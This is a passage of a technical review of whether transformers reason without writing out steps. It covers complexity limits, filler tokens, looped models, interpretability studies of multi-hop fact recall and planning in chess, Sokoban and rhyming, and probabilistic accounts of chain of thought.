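
Merrill and Sabharwal write in their abstract that some simple problems are "provably unsolvable" for transformers that answer immediately. This result assumes that the larger complexity classes do not collapse into TC0, a condition they state in the body of the paper.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on lists of permutations. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Networks that learned to write out the partial results did well. To test whether the written steps helped merely by giving the networks more to learn from, Li and colleagues trained other networks to output the same partial results at earlier positions, without feeding them back in as input. These networks still could not solve the task well, which is good evidence that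 the benefit came from using earlier results as input.

Transformers can carry out any computation a Turing machine can if there is no limit on the number of steps they write. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues that this holds for softmax attention, the kind that real models use. No formula can give the number of steps in advance for every such computation, so the model has to write a special token when it finishes. This fits Nwadike and colleagues' requirement that intermediate results determine when to stop. A forward pass always runs through all its layers, so it could meet this requirement only in a looser sense, for example if the answer were ready early and the remaining layers just passed it on.

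### Dots, loops and continuous thoughts

The simplest way to give a model more computation without having it write out meaningful steps is to let it write filler tokens, such as a row of dots, before the answer. In a 2022 experiment by Wei and colleagues, models that wrote dots did no better than models that answered directly. Li and colleagues explain this by the depth of the computation. A dot carries no intermediate result for the next forward pass to build on, so that pass has to start again from the original question.

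Filler dots give a network more positions at which to compute in parallel. Pfau and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers on problems such as deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero, which for a list of 12 items means checking 220 triples. The networks could solve these problems with dots but not without them, and they learned to use the dots only when trained on specially designed examples. A polynomial number of dots cannot take a transformer beyond TC0, because they make the circuit wider but not deeper. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the dots therefore will not let a transformer compose arbitrarily long lists of permutations.

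Looped transformers gain depth by running the same layers several times, feeding the last layer's output vectors at every position in the text back into the first layer. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), Saunshi and colleagues showed in 2025 that loops can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of iterations. With a logarithmic number of iterations, loops can do strictly more. In the permutation example, ten loops, each with enough layers for one round of pairing, could compose 1,024 permutations, whereas a model that writes only a logarithmic number of tokens stays inside TC0. The comparison somewhat favors loops, since each loop recomputes every position in the text and each written token adds only one.

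Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, tested a method that falls between loops and written steps. Their model feeds its final vector, called a "continuous thought", back in as the next input without first choosing a token. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to replace its written steps with these vectors. It then did better than with written steps on a logic task that required search, but worse on school mathematics.

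Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, explain how continuous thoughts could help with search. Suppose one-way roads lead from town A to B and C, from B to D, and from C to E. After one step, the continuous thought can be a vector that blends A, B and C, and after two steps it can also include D and E. A written token has to name one town, so a model that follows the road to B may have to come back later for C. Zhu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer using continuous thoughts can determine whether one town is reachable from another. It needs at most as many steps as there are roads in the longest of the shortest routes between towns. The best construction they knew of for written tokens took on the order of n² steps for n towns, but this doesn't prove that written tokens need that many.

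### From possible weights to trained models

The impossibility results concern inputs that grow without limit, and they rule out little for a model of a given size. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real context window. A list that fits into this window has fewer than 2¹⁸ = 262,144 instructions, so 18 rounds of pairing are enough to compose it. If each round took four layers, 72 layers would be enough. A network with 80 layers might therefore have weights that compose, in a single forward pass, any list of permutations it can read, without contradicting any of the theorems. When a real model fails at a list of 30, the cause is more likely to be what it has learned than a lack of layers.

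The positive results are also limited, because they show that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out by hand how their transformer simulates a Turing machine. Li and colleagues store the wiring of the circuit in the vectors that encode each token's position, and allow a different network for every input length. In both cases the researchers supply the algorithm, whereas a real model has to learn one from examples.

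Pan and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Yao and colleagues that the training data a model needs to learn to combine k facts without writing anything down grows exponentially with k, though starting with easier examples reduces the amount considerably. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* proves that rewarding correct answers can teach a transformer to reason in written steps, but only with the right training data.

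Measurements from September 2026 show that some trained models fall short of what is possible in theory. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, on tasks that included adding up a list of n numbers and checking whether n brackets match. A computer can do both quickly, and a transformer that writes enough steps could in principle do them without error. The models wrote out their steps, but their accuracy fell roughly exponentially as n grew from 2 to 500.

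For addition, Laber and colleagues fitted a curve in which accuracy falls towards a floor in proportion to e^(−n/ν), where n is the length of the list. A model with a larger ν can handle longer lists. The fitted ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest, and doubling the number of weights multiplied it by about 1.6. There was little evidence that larger models needed fewer tokens to solve the problems.

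We would expect an exponential decline if a model made independent mistakes at a constant rate. If it adds each number correctly with probability q, it adds a list of n numbers correctly with probability qⁿ. Ignoring the floor, a ν of 26 corresponds to an error in about 3.7% of steps, and a ν of 364 to an error in about 0.3%. On this reading, the models have learned a procedure that works at any length but carry it out unreliably. The curve alone is not enough to establish this, because accuracy could also fall if the models switched to rough estimates on long lists. These models are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the error rates are out of date, though the shape of the curve may still hold.

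## Combining facts and applying rules without writing the steps down

A network with dozens of layers could perform several dependent steps in one forward pass, but only experiments can show whether a trained model does. Researchers have mostly studied this with questions that combine two facts. For example, someone who knows that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas can work out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers call each step a hop and the item linking the two facts, here Texas, the bridge entity. A model that answers without writing out the steps may have identified Texas first, or it may have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, which often occur in the same texts.

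### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the middle step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They prompted it with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin".

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The team therefore trained a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers, built from 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many represent something recognisable, such as Texas or capital cities. The replacement is imperfect, so for each text the team added a correction term that nobody can interpret. They copied the attention patterns unchanged from the original model.

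An attribution graph shows how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others and the final output. Lindsey and colleagues removed the weak connections and manually grouped features with related meanings. In the simplified graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Together, the Texas features and the capital-naming features raised the probability of "Austin".

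This graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested it by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features that favour naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named the capital of a different state. When they suppressed the features that favour naming a capital, Claude wrote something that was not a capital. They then found the California features by analysing the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California features, Claude answered "Sacramento".

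A model that relied only on a direct association between Dallas and Austin would still have answered "Austin" after the swap. The Dallas features also drive the Texas features, and together these two results are good evidence that the model took both steps. The swap alone might show only that strong California features favour Sacramento whenever the model is about to name a capital. The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the shortcut and the two-step route both contributed to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes in almost every text they examined.

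The method has serious limits, most of which the team acknowledges. It gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the texts they tried, and the published cases are successes. Because the attention patterns are copied from the model, a graph does not explain why an attention head attended to particular tokens. Some of the tests could not have failed, because the procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees certain effects. The change in the model's actual answer is therefore the most important evidence, but it does not show that the graph is the only description that fits.

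The Dallas result does not seem limited to Claude. *ADAG* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues found very similar circuitry in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

### Knowing both facts without combining them

Models often fail at two-hop questions even when they can answer each half. The order of the layers may be one reason. If a model arrives at "Texas" in layer 20 but stores the link from Texas to Austin in layer 10, it has found the bridge entity, Texas, too late to use that link. Biran and colleagues reported in 2024 that models often resolve the first hop in early layers, but sometimes too late for the second, and that later layers often don't use the result. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats the assumption that successive hops occupy successive layers as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

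Layer order cannot be the whole explanation. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that facts scattered evenly over the layers would be in the right order about half the time. If order were the only obstacle, accuracy should be around 50%, or higher if models store some facts more than once.

To rule out memorised answers, researchers made up 693 sets of facts, each naming a person, their spouse and the city where the spouse was born. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on these facts. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the sets, training also included a two-hop question such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" For the other 243, the models learned only the separate facts. They could recall those facts and could usually combine them in a written chain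 of thought, but without one their accuracy was no better than chance.

Balesni and colleagues then tried to make Llama 3 8B combine two facts internally. They trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, so that the model could retrieve them in the right order, but accuracy stayed at chance. Rewarding the network for representing the bridge entity, which links the two facts, in its activations did not help either. The model sometimes succeeded when both facts appeared together in a training document or in the prompt.

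It also succeeded when only one of the facts was invented. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the combined questions. It would have scored about 65% if it had always combined the facts it could recall. But no training text could have linked a fictional person to the creator of Scala, so the 20% is strong evidence of latent reasoning.

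They suspect the problem comes from the bridge entity's two roles. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when the text is about Russ, and separately learns what follows when "Hay" is an input. Later layers may be unable to use the vector that makes "Hay" a likely output to look up where Hay was born. Writing the name down solves this by making it an input. It remains unclear why one real fact makes such a difference.

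### When training produces a general circuit

Wang and colleagues showed in 2024 that small transformers can learn a general two-hop circuit if training continues long enough, in their case for 50 passes through the data. The circuit emerges through grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, rather suddenly, becomes able to handle new ones. The ratio of two-hop examples to single facts was crucial. According to Balesni and colleagues, the circuits failed on examples unlike those in training. The training examples were also only three tokens long, far shorter than ordinary text.

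Ordinary text seems to produce such circuits slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares 64 training runs, the largest with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of public text. Every model scored at least 99.1% when asked directly for a person's birth year. In the two-hop version, the model had to find the year through another person, whom the question did not ask it to name. Most models then scored close to chance, and only transformers with 8 billion weights reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

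### How many hops recent models manage

The best models are much larger, and they have improved quickly. A typical test question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Few texts would put those two facts together, and a lucky guess is unlikely. GPT-4 (2023) correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions in one such test and 3.9% of the three-hop ones, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro (late 2025) answered 60% and 34%. No model did much better than chance with four hops. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of the questions correctly when it could write out its reasoning, so a lack of knowledge was not the obstacle. There is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated Gemini's scores, because Google does not let users switch off its chain of thought.

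Gemini scored 46% and 18% until the prompt also included a count from 1 to 300 after the question. The count, like filler dots, adds room for parallel computation but no depth.

Retrieving the facts is a large part of the difficulty. When the prompt listed all the relevant facts in tables and repeated them, Claude Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-hop questions without error and more than 75% of four-hop questions correctly.

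OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, goes further. In one chain of questions, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Longer versions describe Belgrade instead of naming it. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, when both had to answer immediately.

| How the question identifies Belgrade | Steps to the answer | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
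|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| As above, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| As above, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

These percentages come from only 20 or 50 attempts at each question, and Astra may have skipped some steps. The last row still suggests that the length of the chain itself causes difficulty, because the percentage fell from 62% to 20% even though Einstein's birthplace is well known.

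Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers a wider range of abilities, with 43 benchmarks and 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5. It tests the models without letting them write any reasoning before they answer, and rates each question by how long a person would need for it. GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes, though the uncertainty range for that time is from under a minute to an hour. A rough estimate for Astra is between eight minutes and an hour, assuming it would score zero on ten hypothetical benchmarks of longer tasks.

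Nobody outside OpenAI knows why Astra is so much better at this. One explanation is that it is a looped transformer, which runs its layers more than once, though the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka describes claims about Astra's architecture as rumours. Looping would solve the problem of facts stored in the wrong order, because a model that found the bridge entity in a late layer could look up the second fact on the next loop.

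### Right answers by the wrong route

A correct answer to a two-hop question is weak evidence that a model combined two facts if there is an easier way to get the answer. For example, a model might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games, so the answer is the United States. A model that ignored the year and named her own country would also be right. Balesni and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Yang and colleagues found that memorised answers can explain much, though not all, of models' success on two-hop questions without a chain of thought.

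Arithmetic makes it easier to control what a model could have memorised. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2 from scratch on problems such as "a = 4 + 3, b = a + 5, c = b − 2, what is c?" The arithmetic was modulo 23, which kept the numbers small. The training problems had one to five steps, and the researchers removed test problems whose opening calculations also occurred in training.

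Lin and colleagues found one of the clearest known cases of latent step-by-step calculation. When the steps always appeared in the order of calculation, the network solved every test problem of up to five steps, 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven, though it had never seen problems of six or seven steps. The researchers replaced activations with those from a slightly different problem and found that each intermediate result formed at the end of its step and passed into later layers at the next step. When they limited attention to the current step, the network failed completely, but it recovered quickly once attention could also reach the previous step.

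The same kind of network failed when the steps appeared in random order, and its accuracy fell as the number of steps grew. It had learned to combine the numbers directly, without working out the variables. In the problem above, 4 + 3 + 5 − 2 gives 10, which is correct whatever the order of the steps. But this method can give the wrong answer when a variable is subtracted. If a = 4 + 3 and b = 12 − a, then b is 5, but adding up the numbers gives 19. Lin and colleagues report that the leading language models of early 2025 had the same weakness when they answered without writing out the steps.

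They conclude that models in general use shortcuts when they reason without writing the steps down. Their results support only the narrower claim that their network learned real steps or a shortcut, depending on its training data. Text from the web contains problems in every order, which favours the shortcut, but much larger models trained on far more text could still have learned both.

### Following variables and syllogisms

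In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) watched a network move from a shortcut to a general procedure. They trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million weights on short programs. Each program had 16 assignments, such as "c = 7", "m = c", "d = 4" and "t = m", and ended with a variable whose value the network had to give. To find the value of t, the network has to trace t to m, m to c and c to 7, and ignore d. Such chains were one to four assignments long.

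Training went through three phases:

- For the first 800 steps, the network learned only that the answer is a digit. It was right about 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing.
- Accuracy then jumped to 56%. The network had learned to give the number on the first line of the program, or sometimes the second, where long chains often begin.
- From about step 34,000, accuracy rose again and finally passed 99.9%, whatever the length of the chain and wherever the answer stood.

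To find out what had changed, Wu and colleagues ran the trained network on pairs of programs that differed only in the number at the start of the chain. They copied activations from one run into the other, one place at a time, and checked where this changed the answer. In most cases, a few attention heads moved the number along the chain from variable to variable. One head took part in both the second and third hops, which suggests that the network partly reuses the same mechanism.

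The network still used the shortcut. If a chain of two or more assignments began on the first line, an early layer sent the number from that line straight to the end of the program. The general mechanism overrode this guess when it was wrong.

Wu and colleagues' suggestion that the network can follow chains of any depth goes beyond their evidence. They tested no chain longer than four steps, and in the four-step programs their interventions traced the number only part of the way. All the hops also have to fit within the network's 12 layers.

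General procedures and learned associations can also compete in models trained on ordinary language. Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models contain a circuit for syllogisms, arguments such as "all A are B; all B are C; so all A are C", and that world knowledge can override it. Like people, a model may then handle the argument correctly when A, B and C are unfamiliar terms but get it wrong when the conclusion contradicts what it has learned.

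### Which definitions these mechanisms meet

Claude's inference from Dallas to Austin meets part of Nwadike and colleagues' definition, because the intermediate result, Texas, determines the next step, though not when to stop. The inference is mixed in Shea's terms, because the link between Texas and Austin is a stored fact about two particular places, but the swap with California suggests that a single procedure connects many states with their capitals.

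The mechanism for tracing variables is a stronger candidate for inference. It performs the same operation whatever the letters and digits are, so it is non-content-specific and probably meets Buckner's lower bound for inference. It might even make bare inferential transitions, since going from "t = m" and "m = 7" to "t = 7" follows a rule of logic, the substitution of equals. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also require sentence-like states, and the interventions show only where a number travels, not whether the activations have that structure.

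Generality alone is not enough. The arithmetic shortcut treats all numbers alike, so it too might count as non-content-specific, but it does not depend on what the variables stand for. The network that calculated step by step used its intermediate results, so it comes closer to what Nwadike and colleagues have in mind.

When world knowledge changes a model's judgment of a syllogism, something other than the logical rule has influenced that step. The step is therefore not a bare inferential transition, though the model may still contain the rule.

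None of these experiments tested whether a model takes its premises to support its conclusion, so Boghossian could accept all their results and still deny that the models reason.

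## Search and planning

When a model works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, each step leads to only one next step. A chess player has several options at every step and often cannot immediately tell which is best. One way to solve such problems is search, which means generating possible continuations, comparing where they lead and discarding the worse ones. Another is a learned policy, which maps a situation directly to a good move. For example, an experienced player may see a knight move that attacks the king and queen at the same time, and play it without imagining what comes next.

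A system's moves alone do not show whether it searches, because a good enough policy would choose the same moves. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require a planning system to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does. To test for this inside a network, researchers look for activations that represent future actions or states, alter them, and check whether the present choice changes. If it does, the network looks ahead, but it may be following only one line of play. Evidence of search also has to show that the network represented rival continuations and dropped some of them. Nwadike and colleagues describe reasoning as a search but require only a single sequence of intermediate states.

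### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, with six layers and one attention head per layer, to find paths in trees. Its input was a shuffled list of the links in a 16-node tree, followed by the goal and the root, and it had to output the path from root to goal. It succeeded on 99.7% of 15,000 trees that were not in its training data.

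Suppose the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, C→F and F→G, the root is A and the goal is G. The network has to choose between B and C, and only C leads to G. Starting from A, it would have to explore both branches. Starting from G, it has nothing to choose, because every node has only one parent. The network works backwards, one link per layer:

1. The head in layer 1 joins the two ends of each link, so that the position for G also holds its parent, F. The network also copies the goal, G, to the last position in the text, where it will predict the next node.
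2. The head in layer 2 finds the link that ends in G and copies F to the last position.
3. The head in layer 3 finds the link that ends in F and copies C.
4. The head in layer 4 finds the link that ends in C and reaches A, where the path starts.

The network now writes C, the node just below A on this chain. In the next forward pass, it climbs from G again and writes F. Then it writes G.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by replacing a head's output with its output for a different tree. The two trees had the same node at the relevant height above the goal, so if the head supplied only that node's identity, the swap should have made no difference. For paths of up to five links, the most that six layers can climb, the network performed almost as well as before.

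For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes, using positions in the text that contain no useful information, such as commas, and joins the pieces where they overlap. Changing the activations at these positions had no effect on paths of up to four links but a large effect on paths of more than five. If this fails too, the last two layers make a sensible guess by favouring any child of the current node that has children of its own.

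This backward chaining is a general procedure that uses intermediate results, but it is hardly search, because the network doesn't have to compare candidates. Working backwards through a road network would also involve choices, since several roads may lead into the same town. The network had only 1.2 million weights and trained only on trees, so we may learn little from it about large language models. A transformer can also do this task by writing out the steps instead of using a layer for each. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that a single-layer transformer can learn to write the path from goal to root and then reverse it.

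### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a token and chooses a move in one forward pass. It learned from games that an earlier version had played with search, so training rewarded it for matching the results of a search but didn't determine how it did so.

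In one of the chess puzzles Jenner and colleagues used, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should represent something about h4 before it plays the knight move. To test this, they ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied the activations for one square into its run on the original board. Doing this in layer 10 for the square where the third move lands typically reduced the probability of the right first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role, the effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

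They also found attention heads that follow the legal moves of particular pieces. One head, for example, connects squares that a rook can move between. When they blocked these heads from passing on what the piece would do after the third move, the right first move became much less likely in 60% of the puzzles. A probe could predict the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

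Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, so their results do not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also did not test whether it compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that it does compare them and that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies considerably between positions.

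A network can look ahead without acting on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and concluded that learned preferences override the look-ahead. Search and a learned policy can therefore coexist in one network and compete, much as the two-step route and the shortcut coexist in Claude.

### Editing a plan in Sokoban

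The most detailed evidence of search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push, such as into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of what each move does. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries activations over to the next move, so it can continue an unfinished computation, which a transformer cannot do in a single forward pass.

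The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes' combined outputs formed routes across the board. These routes sometimes changed before the agent had moved, for example when a promising path turned out to be blocked. When they made the agent wait for five steps, the routes it represented matched its later moves more closely.

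Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent used these routes by building levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and a vector for a direction of movement at the start of the long route. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent then solved the level by the long route, with the range across the three layers.

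| What the edit changed | Vectors from the probes | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The route of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

Part of the edit may have only nudged the agent's next move. But in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the represented plan also changed to follow the long route, which a nudge alone would not explain.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out from the weights how a network of the same design builds its plans. It stores a grid of numbers for each direction. A high number on a square in the grid for "right" means that a box on that square will move right. The network fills in these grids as follows:

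- It starts short pieces of path at the boxes and at the targets.
- It extends them square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and turns mainly when it cannot go straight on.
- Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it.
- When two routes for the same box compete, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last step on a level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared at first, but the slightly stronger one soon eliminated the other. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" grids, both routes remained. Erasing what the network had stored about paths from earlier moves reduced the share of levels it solved by 58%, while erasing its other stored information reduced it by 10.5%.

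This network generates alternatives, compares them and discards some, so it meets the definition of search. It compares routes crudely, without representing their length, and usually prefers shorter ones only because they connect a box to a target sooner. Networks of this kind often pause before a difficult move, and their plans change faster during the pause. That fits Nwadike and colleagues' requirement that the number of steps depend on the problem. But Sokoban suits this design unusually well, because the network has a set of activations for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues leave open whether networks in general can learn to plan in any environment.

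### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The Anthropic team that traced Claude's reasoning from Dallas to Austin also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet. After a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. This suggests that Claude considered possible rhymes in advance instead of looking for one only when it reached the end of the line.

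When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of a line ending in "night". The whole line changed to suit the new ending, which is strong evidence that Claude's representation of the upcoming last word affected the words before it.

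The team found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude had both "rabbit" and "habit" active as rival candidates, but nobody has shown that it compared the lines they would lead to, so this is better evidence of planning than of search.

Other models often do the same task differently. Given the couplet about the carrot, Google's small Gemma-2-2B ended its line with "habit", but *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found no sign that it had planned the word. Its working hypothesis is that the model improvised late in the line, using cues from the sound and the subject. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that amplifying the features for a different rhyme changed the rhyme in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion weights. It did not find strong evidence that the planned rhyme shaped the words before it.

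*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, May 2026) compared models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. Ma and Rui then copied in activations from a run with a different rhyme. Doing this at the line break changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, where the second line took the new rhyme in 63% of attempts. The other models kept using the last word of the first line. If that word was "fright", they could look back at it when they needed a rhyme, so they didn't need to choose "night" in advance.

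The largest Qwen and Llama models thus contained information at the line break that they did not use there. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the experiment shows only that the line break carries the required sound, not that the model has already chosen a word. The 63% figure comes from just five pairs of prompts and has an uncertainty range of 48% to 78%.

Size alone does not explain which models use the line break. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that researchers could change the rhyme there in Gemma2 9B, which is much smaller than the 70-billion-weight Llama model.

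### Trying, checking and going back in writing

A reasoning model can also search in its chain of thought, where each candidate becomes part of the input for later passes. In the number game Countdown, a player has to reach a target by doing arithmetic with given numbers. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 9 and the target is 24, a model might check 3 + 5 + 9, write that it is only 17, and abandon that candidate. It might then set a subgoal of making 15 to add to the 9, and reach it with 3 × 5.

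*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) divided solutions to mathematical problems into episodes such as analysis, exploration, execution and verification. Models without reasoning training spent most of their text carrying out a solution, while reasoning models frequently moved back and forth between exploring and checking. In correct solutions, exploration was more often followed by monitoring or a new analysis than in incorrect ones. This correlation does not show that checking made the solutions correct.

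Renaming the terms in a problem can help show whether a model is searching for a solution or relying on familiar associations. In Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, even moderately large models solve 60–70% of the standard problems. "Mystery" Blocksworld keeps the rules but renames the actions, so that "pick up" becomes "attack". According to *Fluid Representations In Reasoning Models* (2026), Valmeekam and colleagues found in 2024 that ordinary language models dropped to almost zero on this version, while reasoning models did far better. The ordinary models had evidently relied on what they knew about blocks. Prompting such models to write out their steps was not enough to fix this. Pan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Stechly and colleagues in which this prompting helped on Blocksworld only when the examples in the prompt closely resembled the test problems.

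*How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems*, presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, examined whether written checks affect the answer. It used a task adapted from the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution to the standard puzzle takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, or seven moves for three, and follows a simple rule. To move three disks, the player moves the top two to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then puts the two back on top of it. Someone who knows this rule does not have to search, so solving the puzzle is not in itself evidence of search.

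The study tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models from OpenAI. Both solved about 95% of the problems when set to reason at length. Their chains of thought contained six main reasoning patterns, including systematic search, human-like strategic problem solving and the identification of analogies. Systematic search fits the definition most directly. A model that spots an analogy with a puzzle it already knows may be able to reuse its solution.

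The researchers then focused on the passages of strategic problem solving, where the models often checked their own work. They corrected mistaken checks and corrupted correct ones, and found that these edits affected the accuracy of the final answer. The checks were therefore more than commentary on a solution the model had already chosen. The experiment covered only one kind of passage in one task, and other parts of a chain of thought might not affect the answer.

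The researchers also looked for the parts of the network responsible for the models' checking of their work. The gpt-oss models divide their feed-forward layers into many blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. A small set of experts strongly affected whether and how the models checked, and the researchers could induce checking by combining these experts' outputs.

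## Probabilistic inference and what reinforcement learning changes

A reasoning model may write a different chain of thought each time it works through the same problem, so the probability of an answer depends on all the chains it could have written. If x is the question, r a chain of thought and y the answer,

p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)

The symbol Σᵣ means a sum over all possible chains. In *From Efficiency to Adaptivity*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) credit this account of reasoning to Phan and colleagues (2023), who treat the chain as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity between question and answer. Suppose a model sets up a problem correctly in 70% of its chains, and those chains give the right answer 90% of the time. The other 30% give the right answer only 20% of the time. The model's overall chance of a right answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

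The formula holds even if the chain has no effect on the answer, in which case p(y | x, r) is the same for every chain r. Whether models use the chains they write is a separate question of faithfulness.

### Combining facts that rarely occur together

Although writing out steps gives a model no new information about the world, *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) suggests that it helps because each training text tends to cover only closely related things. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the city's climate, but pages about countries rarely mention the climate of the capital. By first writing "Paris", a model asked about the climate of France's capital can rely on two associations it has learned well instead of one it has hardly seen.

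Let A, B and C be statements that are each true or false. The training text links A with B and B with C, but never A with C. If A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = P(C | B) × P(B | A) + P(C | not B) × P(not B | A)

With P(B | A) = 0.9, P(C | B) = 0.8 and P(C | not B) = 0.1, this gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A model that writes a single chain states one value of B instead of calculating this sum. Nine times in ten it writes that B is true and gives C a probability of 0.8, and otherwise it writes that B is false and gives C a probability of 0.1, so only the average over many chains is 0.73.

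Prystawski and colleagues proved that intermediate steps reduce systematic error when variables form a chain and the training data contain only neighbouring pairs. They assume that training fits the data but also pulls every estimate towards 0.5. A and C never occur together, so there are no data to offset this pull, and the direct estimate is 0.5. Suppose each estimate for neighbours is a weighted average, with 90% of the weight on the true probability and 10% on 0.5. The estimates are then 0.86, 0.77 and 0.14, and chaining them gives about 0.68, which is much closer to the true value of 0.73.

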